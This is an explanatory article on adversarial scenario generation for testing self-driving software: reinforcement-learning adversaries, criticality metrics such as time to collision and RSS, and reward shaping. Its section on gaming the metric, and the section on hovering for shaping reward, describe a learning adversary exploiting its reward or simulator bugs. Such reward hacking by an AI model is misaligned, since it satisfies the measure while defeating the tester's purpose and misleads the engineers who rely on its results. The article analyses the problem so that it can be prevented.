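# Adversarial scenario generation for testing self-driving systems: reward design and gaming of the safety metric

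## Testing a self-driving car with an adversary

Adversarial scenario generation tests self-driving software in a driving simulator. The software drives one simulated car, called the ego vehicle. A second program, the adversary, controls another road user, such as a car or a pedestrian, and searches for behaviour that makes the ego vehicle fail, usually by crashing. The result is a scenario, which records the starting conditions and everything each participant does until the run ends. Engineers replay the scenario to look for the fault in their software and correct it.

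To run such a search, the tester needs a numerical reward for useful failures. The reward normally comes from a formula for how dangerous a situation is, such as time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it closes. The formula captures only part of what the tester wants, so an adversary can score highly with crashes that reveal nothing about the tested car.

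### Why random driving is not enough

Crashes are common in total and very rare per mile. An estimated 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, according to the federal road-safety agency, in NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), worked out what a rate like this means for test drives. Let R be the probability that a car completes one mile without a failure. A tester who wants to show that reliability with confidence C needs

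n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

miles without a single failure. For 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and 95% confidence, n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would need 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years.

Real fleets have begun to reach the smaller of these distances. Waymo, which runs a driverless ride-hailing service in several US cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.01 crashes with serious injury or worse per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 0.21. But the company drove those miles after deciding to put the cars into public service, and a safety test should inform that decision.

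Simulated miles cost far less than road miles, but safety-critical events are also rare in simulations of ordinary traffic, as *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) points out. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) treats the problem as estimating a probability. The tester draws a traffic situation X at random from normal traffic, runs it, and records f(X), the lowest time to collision during the run. The quantity to estimate is p, the probability that f(X) falls below a danger threshold. With random draws, one such event appears on average every 1/p runs, and after n runs the estimate of p has a relative error of roughly 1/√(np). If p is one in a million, an estimate good to 10% takes a hundred million runs.

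Rarity also makes learning harder. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, consider a neural network that learns from data of which only a fraction ρ is informative about safety. They show that, under a simplifying assumption, the variance of the learning signal is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the network used only the informative data. If ρ is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times higher, and the signal is lost in the noise. An adversary that starts out driving at random has the same problem if the tester rewards it only for crashes, so designers usually add a shaping term, a small reward at every step for getting closer to a crash.

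Neither replayed traffic recordings nor simulated cars that follow hand-written rules put much pressure on the tested software. Ransiek, Reis and Sax (2024) explain in their review in *Adversarial and Reactive Traffic Agents for Realistic Driving Simulation* that replayed cars follow their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does. Cars that follow hand-written rules do react, but they tend to be overly accommodating and often stop to prevent a collision.

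### One run of the test

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple set-up in which two cars, the ego vehicle and an adversary, drive on a two-lane highway in a two-dimensional simulator called HighwayEnv. Both start at 25 metres per second, with the adversary 32 to 80 metres ahead. The ego vehicle's controller is a neural network that an earlier team trained to drive fast, avoid collisions and keep to the right lane.

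At each step, both controllers receive the same eight numbers, which give each car's position and velocity along and across the road. The adversary picks one of five actions: change lane to the left, change lane to the right, speed up, slow down or carry on. The ego vehicle's controller picks its own action, and the simulator computes each car's next position. The run ends with a collision or after 40 steps.

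At every step in which the cars are closer than a calculated safe distance, the adversary receives a reward between 0 and 1 that grows as the gap shrinks. If the cars collide, a program checks whether the adversary kept the safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. The adversary receives 30 points if it did, and a penalty proportional to the shortfall if it did not.

The last part of the loop changes the adversary by reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, define by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ that sets how much future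 rewards count against immediate ones. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. A policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The adversary learns by changing its policy to maximize the expected total reward.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* that the ego vehicle in this model is part of the adversary's environment, like the road and the laws of motion. The adversary needs no access to the tested software and observes only how it reacts.

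One common algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. After each step, with reward r and next state s′, it makes the correction

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′ and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose that α is 0.1, that the estimate for "slow down" in some state is 2, and that slowing down there has just caused a collision worth 30 points. No state follows a collision, so the new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × (30 − 2) = 4.8. The next time the adversary passes through the state just before, the higher figure enters through the max term and raises the estimate there too. In this way the value of a crash spreads backwards to the moves that prepared it. Humeniuk and colleagues use a deep Q-network, which replaces the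 table of estimates with a neural network so that similar states share what the adversary has learned. Their adversary begins with purely random actions, and the random share falls to 5% over the first fifth of training.

### Other ways to search

Genetic search represents a whole test as a list of numbers and does not use a policy. It runs a population of these lists, keeps those that score best, mixes pairs of them, changes some values at random and repeats. Humeniuk and colleagues apply it to the starting conditions in a further stage of their method. Each list has eleven numbers, which set the position, lane, heading, speed and target lane of both cars and select one of the adversary's recorded performances to replay. Genetic search suits fixed arrangements like these, but Giamattei and colleagues note that it struggles when the adversary has to respond to the ego vehicle during the run.

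Gradient-based trajectory optimisation uses the simulator's equations of motion. The tester writes the adversary's path as a list of numbers, calculates how a small change in each would alter the danger score, shifts the whole path slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. The equations must be differentiable, which the other methods do not require, and the result is one path for one situation. A policy can work in more situations. Qin, Aréchiga and Deshmukh (2019), in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, report that their trained adversaries also worked against different ego vehicles and in different environments.

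The choice of reward may matter more than the choice among these methods. On both controllers that Humeniuk and colleagues tested, genetic search over fixed sequences of actions found more collisions of the kind they wanted than an earlier reinforcement learning adversary whose reward treated all collisions alike. When they rewarded only collisions in which the adversary had kept its distance, reinforcement learning found more of the wanted collisions than genetic search did. Adding the search over starting conditions then raised the number by a further 60% to 70%.

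### Four demands on a failure

A tester wants to find collisions that the ego vehicle could have avoided, as in the following cut-in. The ego vehicle is driving at 25 metres per second in the right lane. The adversary, travelling at 20 metres per second in the left lane, changes into the right lane 40 metres ahead and holds its speed. The gap closes at 5 metres per second, so the ego vehicle has eight seconds to avoid a collision. Gentle braking at 1 metre per second squared would match the speeds and use up only 12.5 metres of the gap. The ego vehicle does not brake, and it hits the adversary from behind.

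This failure is worth finding because the ego vehicle contributed to it by not braking, a better driver would have avoided it, cars often change lanes like this, and, we assume, nobody has found it before. A small change to the scenario can violate any one of these requirements without affecting the others.

An adversary can cause a crash by merging behind the ego vehicle and hitting its rear while the ego vehicle keeps a steady speed. The ego vehicle did nothing wrong, so its engineers have nothing to fix, even though it could have avoided the crash by moving into the empty lane. Such crashes also happen on real roads, and front-to-rear collisions are the largest group among the injury crashes that Waymo lists, regardless of fault.

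If the adversary cuts in only 4 metres ahead at 15 metres per second, with a truck on one side of the ego vehicle and a barrier on the other, no driving policy can prevent a collision. Even hard braking at 8 metres per second squared would need a gap of more than 6 metres. Speeding up at that moment would still be a mistake and would make the impact worse.

The scenario is unrealistic if the adversary crosses into the right lane within a tenth of a second, because moving 3.5 metres in that time requires a sideways speed of 35 metres per second, which no car can reach. The ego vehicle's error is still real and avoidable, since it has a comfortable 40 metres in which to react and again fails to brake.

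The remaining variant repeats the original cut-in at 41 metres. It is a valid failure, but the engineers already know about it. Such repeats can make up most of a test report. Humeniuk and colleagues removed near-duplicates from their results, which left about 200 failures per controller. They then grouped these by the sequence of lane changes and braking that led to the crash, and found about 12 patterns.

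Existing methods meet some of these demands better than others. *SaFeR* (2026), a scenario generator, treats danger, feasibility and realism as competing aims, and constrains its adversary so that the scenario remains solvable. Humeniuk and colleagues check only the adversary's conduct before the crash, and if they find no fault there, they attribute the failure to the ego vehicle. Their rule would accept the original cut-in, since 40 metres exceeds the 32.5 metres that their formula requires at these speeds. The rule is a sensible shortcut, but it tests contribution and avoidability with a single check.

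### Gaming the metric

An adversary games the metric when it earns a high reward without producing the kind of failure the tester wanted. Machine learning researchers call this reward hacking when a learning system does it. Their broader term, specification gaming, covers any system that satisfies its literal instructions but misses their purpose. An older form of the idea is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The adversary doesn't need to intend to cheat, because it is optimised only for the reward and therefore serves the tester's purpose only as far as the reward captures it.

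A worthless result can have three causes, each needing a different fix. The most direct is a reward that omits part of the tester's aim. If every collision earns the same reward, ramming the ego vehicle scores as well as any other way of causing a crash, and Humeniuk and colleagues identify this as a weakness of many existing methods. The search has worked correctly in this case, so the tester has to change the reward.

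Alternatively, the adversary may exploit an error in the simulator, for example a contact that the program registers before the cars touch. How much room is there for this? Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, searched for roads on which three lane-keeping systems would leave their lane, and re-ran the failures in other simulators. When the search used a single simulator, only 47% of the failures on average also occurred in the others. A search that ran every test in two simulators at once raised the share to 70%. Their tests had no traffic adversary, and some of the disagreement may be plain instability. Simulators can give different outcomes for identical inputs, and *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) traces this in a simulated mobile robot to causes such as communication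 delays. The figures therefore show how far failures depend on the simulator, and an adversary that searches for crashes will find such weaknesses without looking for them. (Sorokin and colleagues call a failure "valid" if it recurs across simulators, while Humeniuk and colleagues call it "valid" if the adversary kept its distance. The word has no fixed meaning in this literature.)

The third cause is a search that has not converged: the adversary has not yet learned to maximise its reward. The output can look like gaming, but it isn't. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) credits reinforcement learning with finding more unusual dangerous cases than random sampling, but it has this advantage only if the adversary has learned. Giamattei and colleagues repeated a 2023 experiment in which a Q-learning adversary had beaten random testing,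 and found no significant difference once both used the same collision sensors. The adversary's table had a separate row for every distinct combination of 19 variables, most of them continuous, so it rarely encountered the same state twice and could learn almost nothing. With a deep Q-network and a single objective, the adversary caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on two of three routes.

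On the remaining route, a left turn, the adversary caused fewer collisions. It had learned to stay close to the ego vehicle, which earned up to 100 points per step, even though a collision earned a million. An adversary that maximised this reward would have caused a collision. This one had not finished learning, and the reward for closeness had led it away from collisions.

A tester can often tell these causes apart. If the reward is no higher than random actions would earn, the search has probably not converged. If the reward is high but the crash disappears in another simulator, the fault is probably in the original simulator. If the crash earns a high reward and recurs in another simulator, but engineers learn nothing from it, the problem is probably the reward.

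In adversarial testing, the system that games its reward is the testing tool, whereas most discussions of reward hacking concern a system that people intend to use. The tool never drives on a road, so the harm comes from misleading test results. Engineers may spend weeks on collisions that no car could have prevented, or make their car overly cautious to pass the test. Meanwhile, the search may use up its computing budget before it finds the car's real faults.

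## Safety metrics and what they leave out

The formulas that an adversary's reward uses to measure danger are called criticality metrics, and most come from road-safety research on human drivers. Crashes alone gave researchers too little data, so from the late 1960s they also counted near misses, and they needed a numerical measure to decide which encounters qualified. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) reviews 43 such metrics and defines criticality as the combined risk to everyone involved if the present situation continues.

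Most metrics include a prediction of how a situation will continue. The simplest prediction is that all road users keep their present speed and direction. Metrics with different predictions can rank the same situations differently, as the following three examples show. In each example, the ego vehicle drives at 25 m/s behind another car in the same lane and can brake at no more than 4 m/s², as on a wet road.

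- **Slow approach:** the gap is 10 metres and closes at 5 metres per second.
- **Fast approach:** the gap is 40 metres and closes at 20 metres per second.
- **Tailgating:** the gap is 1 metre and both cars drive at the same speed.

In the formulas below, d is the gap in metres and v is the closing speed in metres per second.

### Distance and time to collision

The minimum distance is the smallest gap during a run, in metres:

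d_min = min d(t) over all times t

Minimum distance records what happened and requires no assumptions about future motion, but it ignores speed. By this measure, tailgating is the most dangerous of the three situations and the fast approach is the least. A predictive variant, the distance of closest encounter, is the smallest gap that two road users would reach on their predicted paths. Westhofen and colleagues reject this variant for a study of left turns because it doesn't account enough for the turning car's speed.

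Time to collision, in seconds, is

TTC = d / v if v is greater than 0, and infinite otherwise.

Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time until two cars would collide if both kept their present speeds. Two approaches can both have a TTC of 2 seconds even when one has four times the closing speed of the other. A car tailgating at the same speed as the car ahead has an infinite TTC, which normally means no danger. Yet if the gap is about 1 metre and the car ahead brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the gap closes in 0.7 seconds, about the time a driver needs to react.

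Time to collision (TTC) works best when one car follows another. At a junction, it is finite only if both vehicles, at their present speeds, would reach the same place at the same moment. Two cars that would miss each other by a fraction of a second therefore have an infinite TTC, and a slight change of heading can drop it to 2 seconds. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a two-dimensional version that predicts the area each vehicle will cover and returns the earliest time the areas overlap. This extends TTC to crossings, turns and lane changes, but near misses without a predicted overlap still get no finite value.

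### How hard and how soon to brake

The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) compares the closing speed with the room left for braking. Suppose that the car ahead keeps its speed and the ego vehicle brakes immediately at a constant rate b. By the time the speeds match, the gap has shrunk by v²/(2b). The cars do not touch if this is less than d, so the limiting rate, in metres per second squared, is

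DRAC = v² / (2d)

The slow approach requires braking at 25/20 = 1.25 metres per second squared, and the fast approach 400/80 = 5. A car that can brake at 4 can avoid a collision only in the slow approach. In the fast one, it would need 50 metres to match speeds but has only 40, so it hits the car ahead with a closing speed of about 9 metres per second. The formula can also be written as v/(2 × TTC), where v is the closing speed, so when two situations have the same TTC, the one with the higher closing speed needs harder braking.

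Time to brake (TTB) is the time the ego vehicle can still wait before it must brake as hard as it can. Let b now be its maximum deceleration. If it waits for a time τ, the gap shrinks to d − vτ, and braking then uses up v²/(2b). The last safe moment is when these are equal:

d − vτ = v² / (2b)

Dividing by v and solving for τ gives

TTB = TTC − v / (2b)

In the slow approach this is 2 − 5/8 = 1.375 seconds. In the fast approach it is 2 − 20/8 = −0.5 seconds, so the car should have started braking half a second ago. Westhofen and colleagues assign minus infinity once braking is too late, but they allow negative values for analysis, and these show how late it is.

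*AuthSim* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which compares rewards built on several of these metrics, gives the formula with a plus sign. If deceleration is a positive number, as in the paper's other formulas, the slow approach gets 2 + 0.625 = 2.625 seconds and the fast approach gets 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 seconds. This reverses the order, so the fast approach appears to leave the car more time even though the car cannot avoid the collision by braking. The printed formula would be correct if deceleration were negative, but the formula alone does not establish what the code computed.

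Both braking metrics are calculated as if the car ahead will hold its speed, so tailgating gives a DRAC of 0 and an infinite TTB, which indicate no danger. They also leave out steering. Westhofen and colleagues give a formula for the sideways acceleration needed to clear another car. For two cars in line and with no sideways motion, it reduces to the sum of their widths divided by TTC². With cars 1.8 metres wide, this is 3.6/4 = 0.9 metres per second squared in both approaches, a gentle swerve. If the next lane is free, the ego vehicle can avoid a collision in the fast approach by steering, even though it can no longer do so by braking. In *Criticality Metrics*, an online supplement to the review, Westhofen (2026) therefore rates TTB as less specific for automated cars than for human drivers, who mostly react by braking.

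### Post-encroachment time

When paths cross, researchers often use post-encroachment time (PET), which is the time between one road user leaving a shared stretch of road and the next one entering it, in seconds:

PET = t_enter(second) − t_leave(first)

If a pedestrian leaves a crossing at 3.0 seconds and a car enters it at 4.2 seconds, the post-encroachment time (PET) is 1.2 seconds. PET involves no prediction, so it can be calculated only once the second road user has arrived.

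*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) lists several thresholds for post-encroachment time (PET) from earlier work: below 1 second for a serious conflict, 1.5 seconds as a critical value, and above 2 seconds for normal interaction. A standard program for analysing traffic conflicts uses 5 seconds by default. The assessment assigns collisions a PET of 0, a convention it needs because, as Westhofen notes, PET is undefined if the second road user enters the conflict area before the first has left.

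PET can also miss a close call. Suppose the car brakes hard, stops half a metre short of the pedestrian, waits, and drives on six seconds after the crossing has cleared. PET is then six seconds, above all of these thresholds. Westhofen rates its sensitivity as medium for this reason. It rates PET's specificity as high because harmless encounters seldom produce a low value.

### The RSS safe distance and proper response

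Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) includes a rule for who must do what, in addition to a measure of distance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, as a mathematical reading of the legal duty to take reasonable care. For a rear car at speed v_r and a front car at speed v_f, the safe distance in metres is

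d_safe = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. It covers the worst case within set limits. The front car brakes as hard as b_max. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, during which it may even accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b_min or harder. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the front car.

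With ρ = 0.5 seconds and a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance for tailgating at 25 metres per second is 12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 39.1, or about 58 metres. The actual gap is 1 metre, so RSS detects the danger that TTC and both braking metrics miss.

| | Slow approach | Fast approach | Tailgating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual gap | 10 m | 40 m | 1 m |
| TTC | 2 s | 2 s | infinite |
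| DRAC | 1.25 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 0 |
| TTB | 1.375 s | −0.5 s | infinite |
| RSS safe distance | 72 m | 96 m | 58 m |

The results depend heavily on the chosen limits. In the cut-in described earlier, the adversary moves into the ego vehicle's lane 40 metres ahead at 20 metres per second. With the values above, the safe distance at these speeds is 72 metres, so the adversary has cut in too close. If b_min is 7 instead of 4, the safe distance falls to 36 metres and the same cut-in is acceptable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a higher b_max covers more of what the front car might do but makes driving more defensive, and that with an infinite value the ego vehicle would have to treat every moving car as if it stood still. They want regulators to set the values.

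RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. A car drifting towards its neighbour at speed u may accelerate sideways at up to a_lat during the response time, which brings it to u_ρ = u + ρa_lat, and must then brake sideways at b_lat or harder. It drifts by

s = ρ(u + u_ρ)/2 + u_ρ² / (2b_lat)

The safe sideways distance is the sum of both cars' drifts plus a small margin, because no car holds a perfectly straight line.

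A situation is dangerous only if both the lengthwise and sideways distances are unsafe. The proper response depends on which became unsafe last. If it was the lengthwise distance, the rear car must not accelerate at more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than b_max. If it was the sideways distance, both cars must stop drifting towards each other. If the cars collide, a car that did not respond properly is responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if everyone responds properly and stays within the assumed limits.

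Blame for the cut-in depends on the safe distance. If it is 36 metres, the adversary enters the lane legitimately. The gap then shrinks below 36 metres, and the ego vehicle is responsible because it fails to brake. If the safe distance is 72 metres, the lengthwise gap was already unsafe before the lane change, and the adversary is responsible because it should have stopped moving sideways. A further rule requires a car to make up for another's mistake if it can do so without causing a second accident. Under that rule the ego vehicle also responded improperly, since gentle braking would have prevented the crash.

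A car can be at fault even when it is hit from behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car that rolls backwards down a hill into the car behind it, where common sense puts the blame on the front car. A collision may also involve no improper behaviour by the ego vehicle. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) simulated a car that brakes strongly for a pedestrian, who still collides with its front corner. By the RSS rules they used, the car responded properly at every step.

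*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) points out that a proper response is not necessarily good driving, because it can be harsh and uncomfortable. Westhofen and colleagues add that RSS does not cover some cases involving braking, slopes and changing road surfaces, or errors in what the car perceives.

### Intended uses and current practice

Westhofen and colleagues match metrics to uses such as triggering emergency brakes, filtering recorded traffic for dangerous moments and setting pass marks for tests. Their method is to list what a use requires and discard every metric that fails. For an unprotected left turn across oncoming traffic, with simple predictions of motion, they discard TTC and TTB because these need a predicted collision, and keep PET and several measures of required acceleration. RSS drops out because their version of it returns only "dangerous" or "not dangerous", which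 gives an optimiser nothing to improve step by step. (A tester can get around this by using the difference between the actual gap and the safe distance.)

One use they consider is search-based testing, which includes adversarial methods. For this use, they want a metric that can rank situations, changes little when the danger changes little, and misses few dangerous cases. They are less strict about false alarms, which they think make testing less efficient but not less safe. They present these requirements as expert hypotheses open to debate, and the one on false alarms seems too lenient for an adversary. A metric that is rarely wrong in ordinary traffic can be wrong very often in the high-scoring situations that an adversary seeks out.

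Recent work still relies on the old formulas. *AgentDrive* (2026), a collection of driving scenarios generated with a language model, uses the lowest TTC in a run as its main indicator. Its thresholds are 0.5 seconds for an unsafe event and 1 second for a near miss, whereas Westhofen lists values from 1 to 3 seconds in earlier studies. The fast approach, with a TTC of 2 seconds, would count as safe under *AgentDrive*'s thresholds, even though the ego vehicle can no longer brake in time.

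*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* adapts its metrics to the manoeuvre. It uses post-encroachment time (PET) at junctions, at roundabouts and for pedestrians and cyclists. If an oncoming car strays into the lane, the right response is to steer, so the assessment replaces minimum time to collision, clearance and PET with measures such as the time until the tested car is back within 0.2 metres of its original line. After a cut-in, it also measures how long the tested car takes to regain 90% of its earlier speed, because a long recovery suggests the car braked more than necessary.

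*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested several general formulas for identifying danger on simulated accidents with about 5.5 million labelled objects. Time-to-collision (TTC) found only 8% of the objects labelled critical, though 99% of the objects it marked were correct. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) found 24%, and 70% of the objects it marked were correct. These figures are rough guides at best, because there is no agreed standard to test against. The labels show which objects a car needs to notice, a broader category than imminent danger, and one of the two labelling methods itself uses TTC and RSS. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) argues more generally that such scores mainly reflect their own assumptions,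 because nobody has calibrated them directly against observed collisions.

### The four demands

The metrics differ in how well they can measure the four requirements of contribution, avoidability, realism and novelty. In a rear-end crash, minimum distance and time to collision (TTC) both fall to zero, whatever led up to it. Post-encroachment time (PET) is zero for every collision by convention. The lowest values in a run can therefore be used to tell crashes from near misses, but not to judge whether a crash is useful.

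Only Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) directly takes into account whether the ego vehicle contributed to the danger, through its rule of proper response. Minimum distance and time to collision (TTC) are the same whether the ego vehicle hits the adversary or the adversary hits it from behind. A tester can count only cars ahead of the ego vehicle, as *AgentDrive* does, but this still includes adversaries that cut in recklessly. Deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) and time to brake (TTB) measure how hard and how soon the ego vehicle must brake, whether its inattention or the adversary's manoeuvre created the need.

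DRAC and TTB can indicate whether braking could prevent a crash, provided that the tester calculates them at the right moment. In the original cut-in, DRAC is only 0.31 metres per second squared when the adversary enters the lane. The ego vehicle does not brake, and DRAC rises to 12.5 by the time the gap is 1 metre. In the unavoidable variant, where the adversary cuts in 4 metres ahead at 15 metres per second, DRAC is 12.5 from the start. A reward for the highest DRAC in a run would not distinguish between the two cases. The value at the start of the adversary's manoeuvre would, although a free lane for steering could still make a crash avoidable when braking could not. Under RSS, a safe distance at the start means that a proper response would have prevented the collision within the assumed limits, but an unsafe distance does not mean that the collision was unavoidable. In the slow approach,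 the gap is 62 metres shorter than the safe distance, yet light braking is enough to avoid a collision.

None of the metrics measures realism. An adversary that crosses into the lane in a tenth of a second, 40 metres ahead and 5 metres per second slower, produces the same TTC of 8 seconds as one that changes lanes normally at that distance and speed. Even RSS can fail to flag the manoeuvre, because its limits on sideways acceleration apply only in dangerous situations, and here the gap exceeds the safe distance of 36 metres. Where the limits do apply, they define what other drivers may assume and don't measure how often people drive that way.

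These metrics also can't measure novelty, because each is computed from a single run without reference to earlier ones. Similar scores don't reliably show that two runs test the same thing. Cut-ins at 40 and 41 metres have TTCs of 8 and 8.2 seconds and expose the same fault, but the slow and fast approaches have the same TTC and call for different responses.

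## Turning a safety metric into a reward

A criticality metric scores a moment or a whole run. An adversary that learns by trial and error needs more than that: a payment at each step, which adds up to a total worth maximising. Most adversarial rewards share the same parts. The adversary receives a bonus B once, when it collides with the ego vehicle. A shaping term s pays at every step for closeness or risk, and this is where metrics such as time to collision enter. A penalty p discourages behaviour that would spoil the test, such as leaving the road or hitting a third car. Weights w_s and w_p set how much the shaping term and the penalty count. For a run that ends in a collision after T steps, the total is

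total = Σ γ^t (w_s s_t − w_p p_t) + γ^T B

where the sum runs over the steps t = 0 to T − 1 and γ is the discount factor. Without a collision, the last term disappears. Some designers also make the bonus depend on the adversary's conduct, as Humeniuk and colleagues do, or add a term for realistic driving.

Designers usually have to transform the metric before using it as s. Time to collision (TTC), for example, falls as danger rises, so a designer might set s to 1 − TTC/4 when TTC is below 4 seconds and to 0 otherwise. The reward still omits whatever the metric omits. The slow and fast approaches from the previous section, each with a TTC of 2 seconds, would both receive 0.5 per step, although the ego vehicle can brake in time in only one of them.

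Only the ratios between the bonus and the weights affect which behaviour is best, since doubling all of them doubles every total. A penalty therefore doesn't prevent a behaviour if the bonus is large enough to outweigh it. With B = 30 and a penalty of 5 per step off the road, an adversary that crosses the verge for three steps to reach the ego vehicle still gains 15. To rule out a behaviour altogether, the designer has to remove it from the search. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) does this by rejecting any path on which the adversary would hit other traffic.

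### Why a collision bonus alone is hard to learn from

The simplest reward would be the bonus with no shaping term. It is closest to what the tester asked for, but the adversary learns nothing from it until a crash happens by chance. If all the estimates in Q-learning start at zero, steps without reward leave them at zero. If a crash requires one particular sequence of eight actions and the adversary has five choices at each step, random choices produce that sequence on average once in 5^8 = 390,625 attempts.

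The first crash doesn't help much either. In the basic form of the algorithm, the crash's value spreads back only one step with each run along the same path, so the first move of a ten-step manoeuvre gets no credit until the tenth run.

Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, treat the search for failures as a hard-exploration problem, in which the rewards do not help the learner explore. They simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing the road and used go-explore, an algorithm that stores promising situations and returns to them to search further. It found failures without a reward based on the distance between car and pedestrian, in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve. A shaping term, such as a distance reward, is therefore one of several remedies, though it is the usual one and is easy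 to add to an existing method.

### When hovering pays more than crashing

The trouble with a shaping term is that the adversary can live off it. Take a run of at most 40 steps and a shaping term equal to 1 minus the gap divided by the safe distance, with a weight of 1. An adversary at half the safe distance earns 0.5 per step. It can hover there until the run ends, or stay for 10 steps and then crash, which ends the run and brings the bonus. Without discounting:

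hovering = 40 × 0.5 = 20

crashing = 10 × 0.5 + B = 5 + B

Hovering is the better plan for the adversary if B is below 15, the reward it would lose by ending the run 30 steps early.

With a discount factor of 0.95, each payment is worth 5% less than the one before, and the totals are geometric sums:

hovering = 0.5 × (1 − 0.95^40) / (1 − 0.95) = 8.71

crashing = 0.5 × (1 − 0.95^10) / (1 − 0.95) + 0.95^10 × B = 4.01 + 0.599B

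These are equal when B = 4.70 / 0.599, or about 7.9. The threshold is lower because most of the income that a crash forgoes lies in the future, where discounting shrinks it. In general, if hovering pays c per step and n steps remain, crashing is better only when

B > c (1 − γ^n) / (1 − γ)

The threshold is sensitive to seemingly technical choices. A discount factor of 0.99, which several of the designs below use, raises it from 7.9 to 13. Without a time limit on the run, the threshold is 10 at a discount factor of 0.95 and 50 at 0.99. An adversary that can hover at a tenth of the safe distance earns 0.9 per step, which raises the threshold to 14 even with the time limit and a discount factor of 0.95. These figures hold only if every attempted crash succeeds. If half the attempts end the run without a collision, the bonus must be twice as large.

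In the design that Giamattei and colleagues tested, even a million-point crash bonus did not stop a half-trained adversary from hovering on one route. Very large bonuses also make the value estimates jump. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single million-point crash bonus moves one estimate by 100,000 and leaves neighboring estimates unchanged.

The designer could also penalise distance instead of rewarding closeness. If the adversary loses 0.5 per step at half the safe distance, it loses 20 by hovering and 5, before the bonus, by crashing, so crashing scores higher even if B is zero. But this penalty also favours ending the run by any means. Driving off the road at the first step loses only 0.5 before any off-road penalty. If the simulator stops the run there, the bonus and the off-road penalty must total more than 4.5 for crashing to score higher. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which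 examines rewards generated by language models, likewise warns that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer runs or delayed endings.

### Paying for changes in closeness

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which here could be the closeness of the two cars. For moving from state s to state s′, the adversary receives

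F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

It earns something when it approaches and pays it back when it retreats. Over a run of T steps, nearly everything cancels. Each step adds the potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts it again, which leaves

Σ γ^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a run can end, the sum is −Φ(s_0), whatever the adversary does. This shifts the total reward of every policy from the same starting point by the same amount, so the policy that was best without shaping is still best with it. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without more knowledge of the particular problem, the designer can't guarantee that any other kind of added reward will leave the best policy unchanged.

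In the example, the potential is 0.5 at half the safe distance. With a discount factor of 0.95, the shaping reward for each step of hovering is now 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.025. The last step's shaping reward is −0.5 because the potential drops to zero. The discounted sum of these rewards is −0.5. An adversary that crashes after 10 steps receives the same discounted sum, plus its bonus.

| Shaping term | Hovering | Crashing after 10 steps | Bonus must exceed |
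|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness, no discount | 20 | 5 + B | 15 |
| Closeness, discount factor 0.95 | 8.71 | 4.01 + 0.599B | 7.9 |
| Change in closeness, discount factor 0.95 | −0.5 | −0.5 + 0.599B | 0 |

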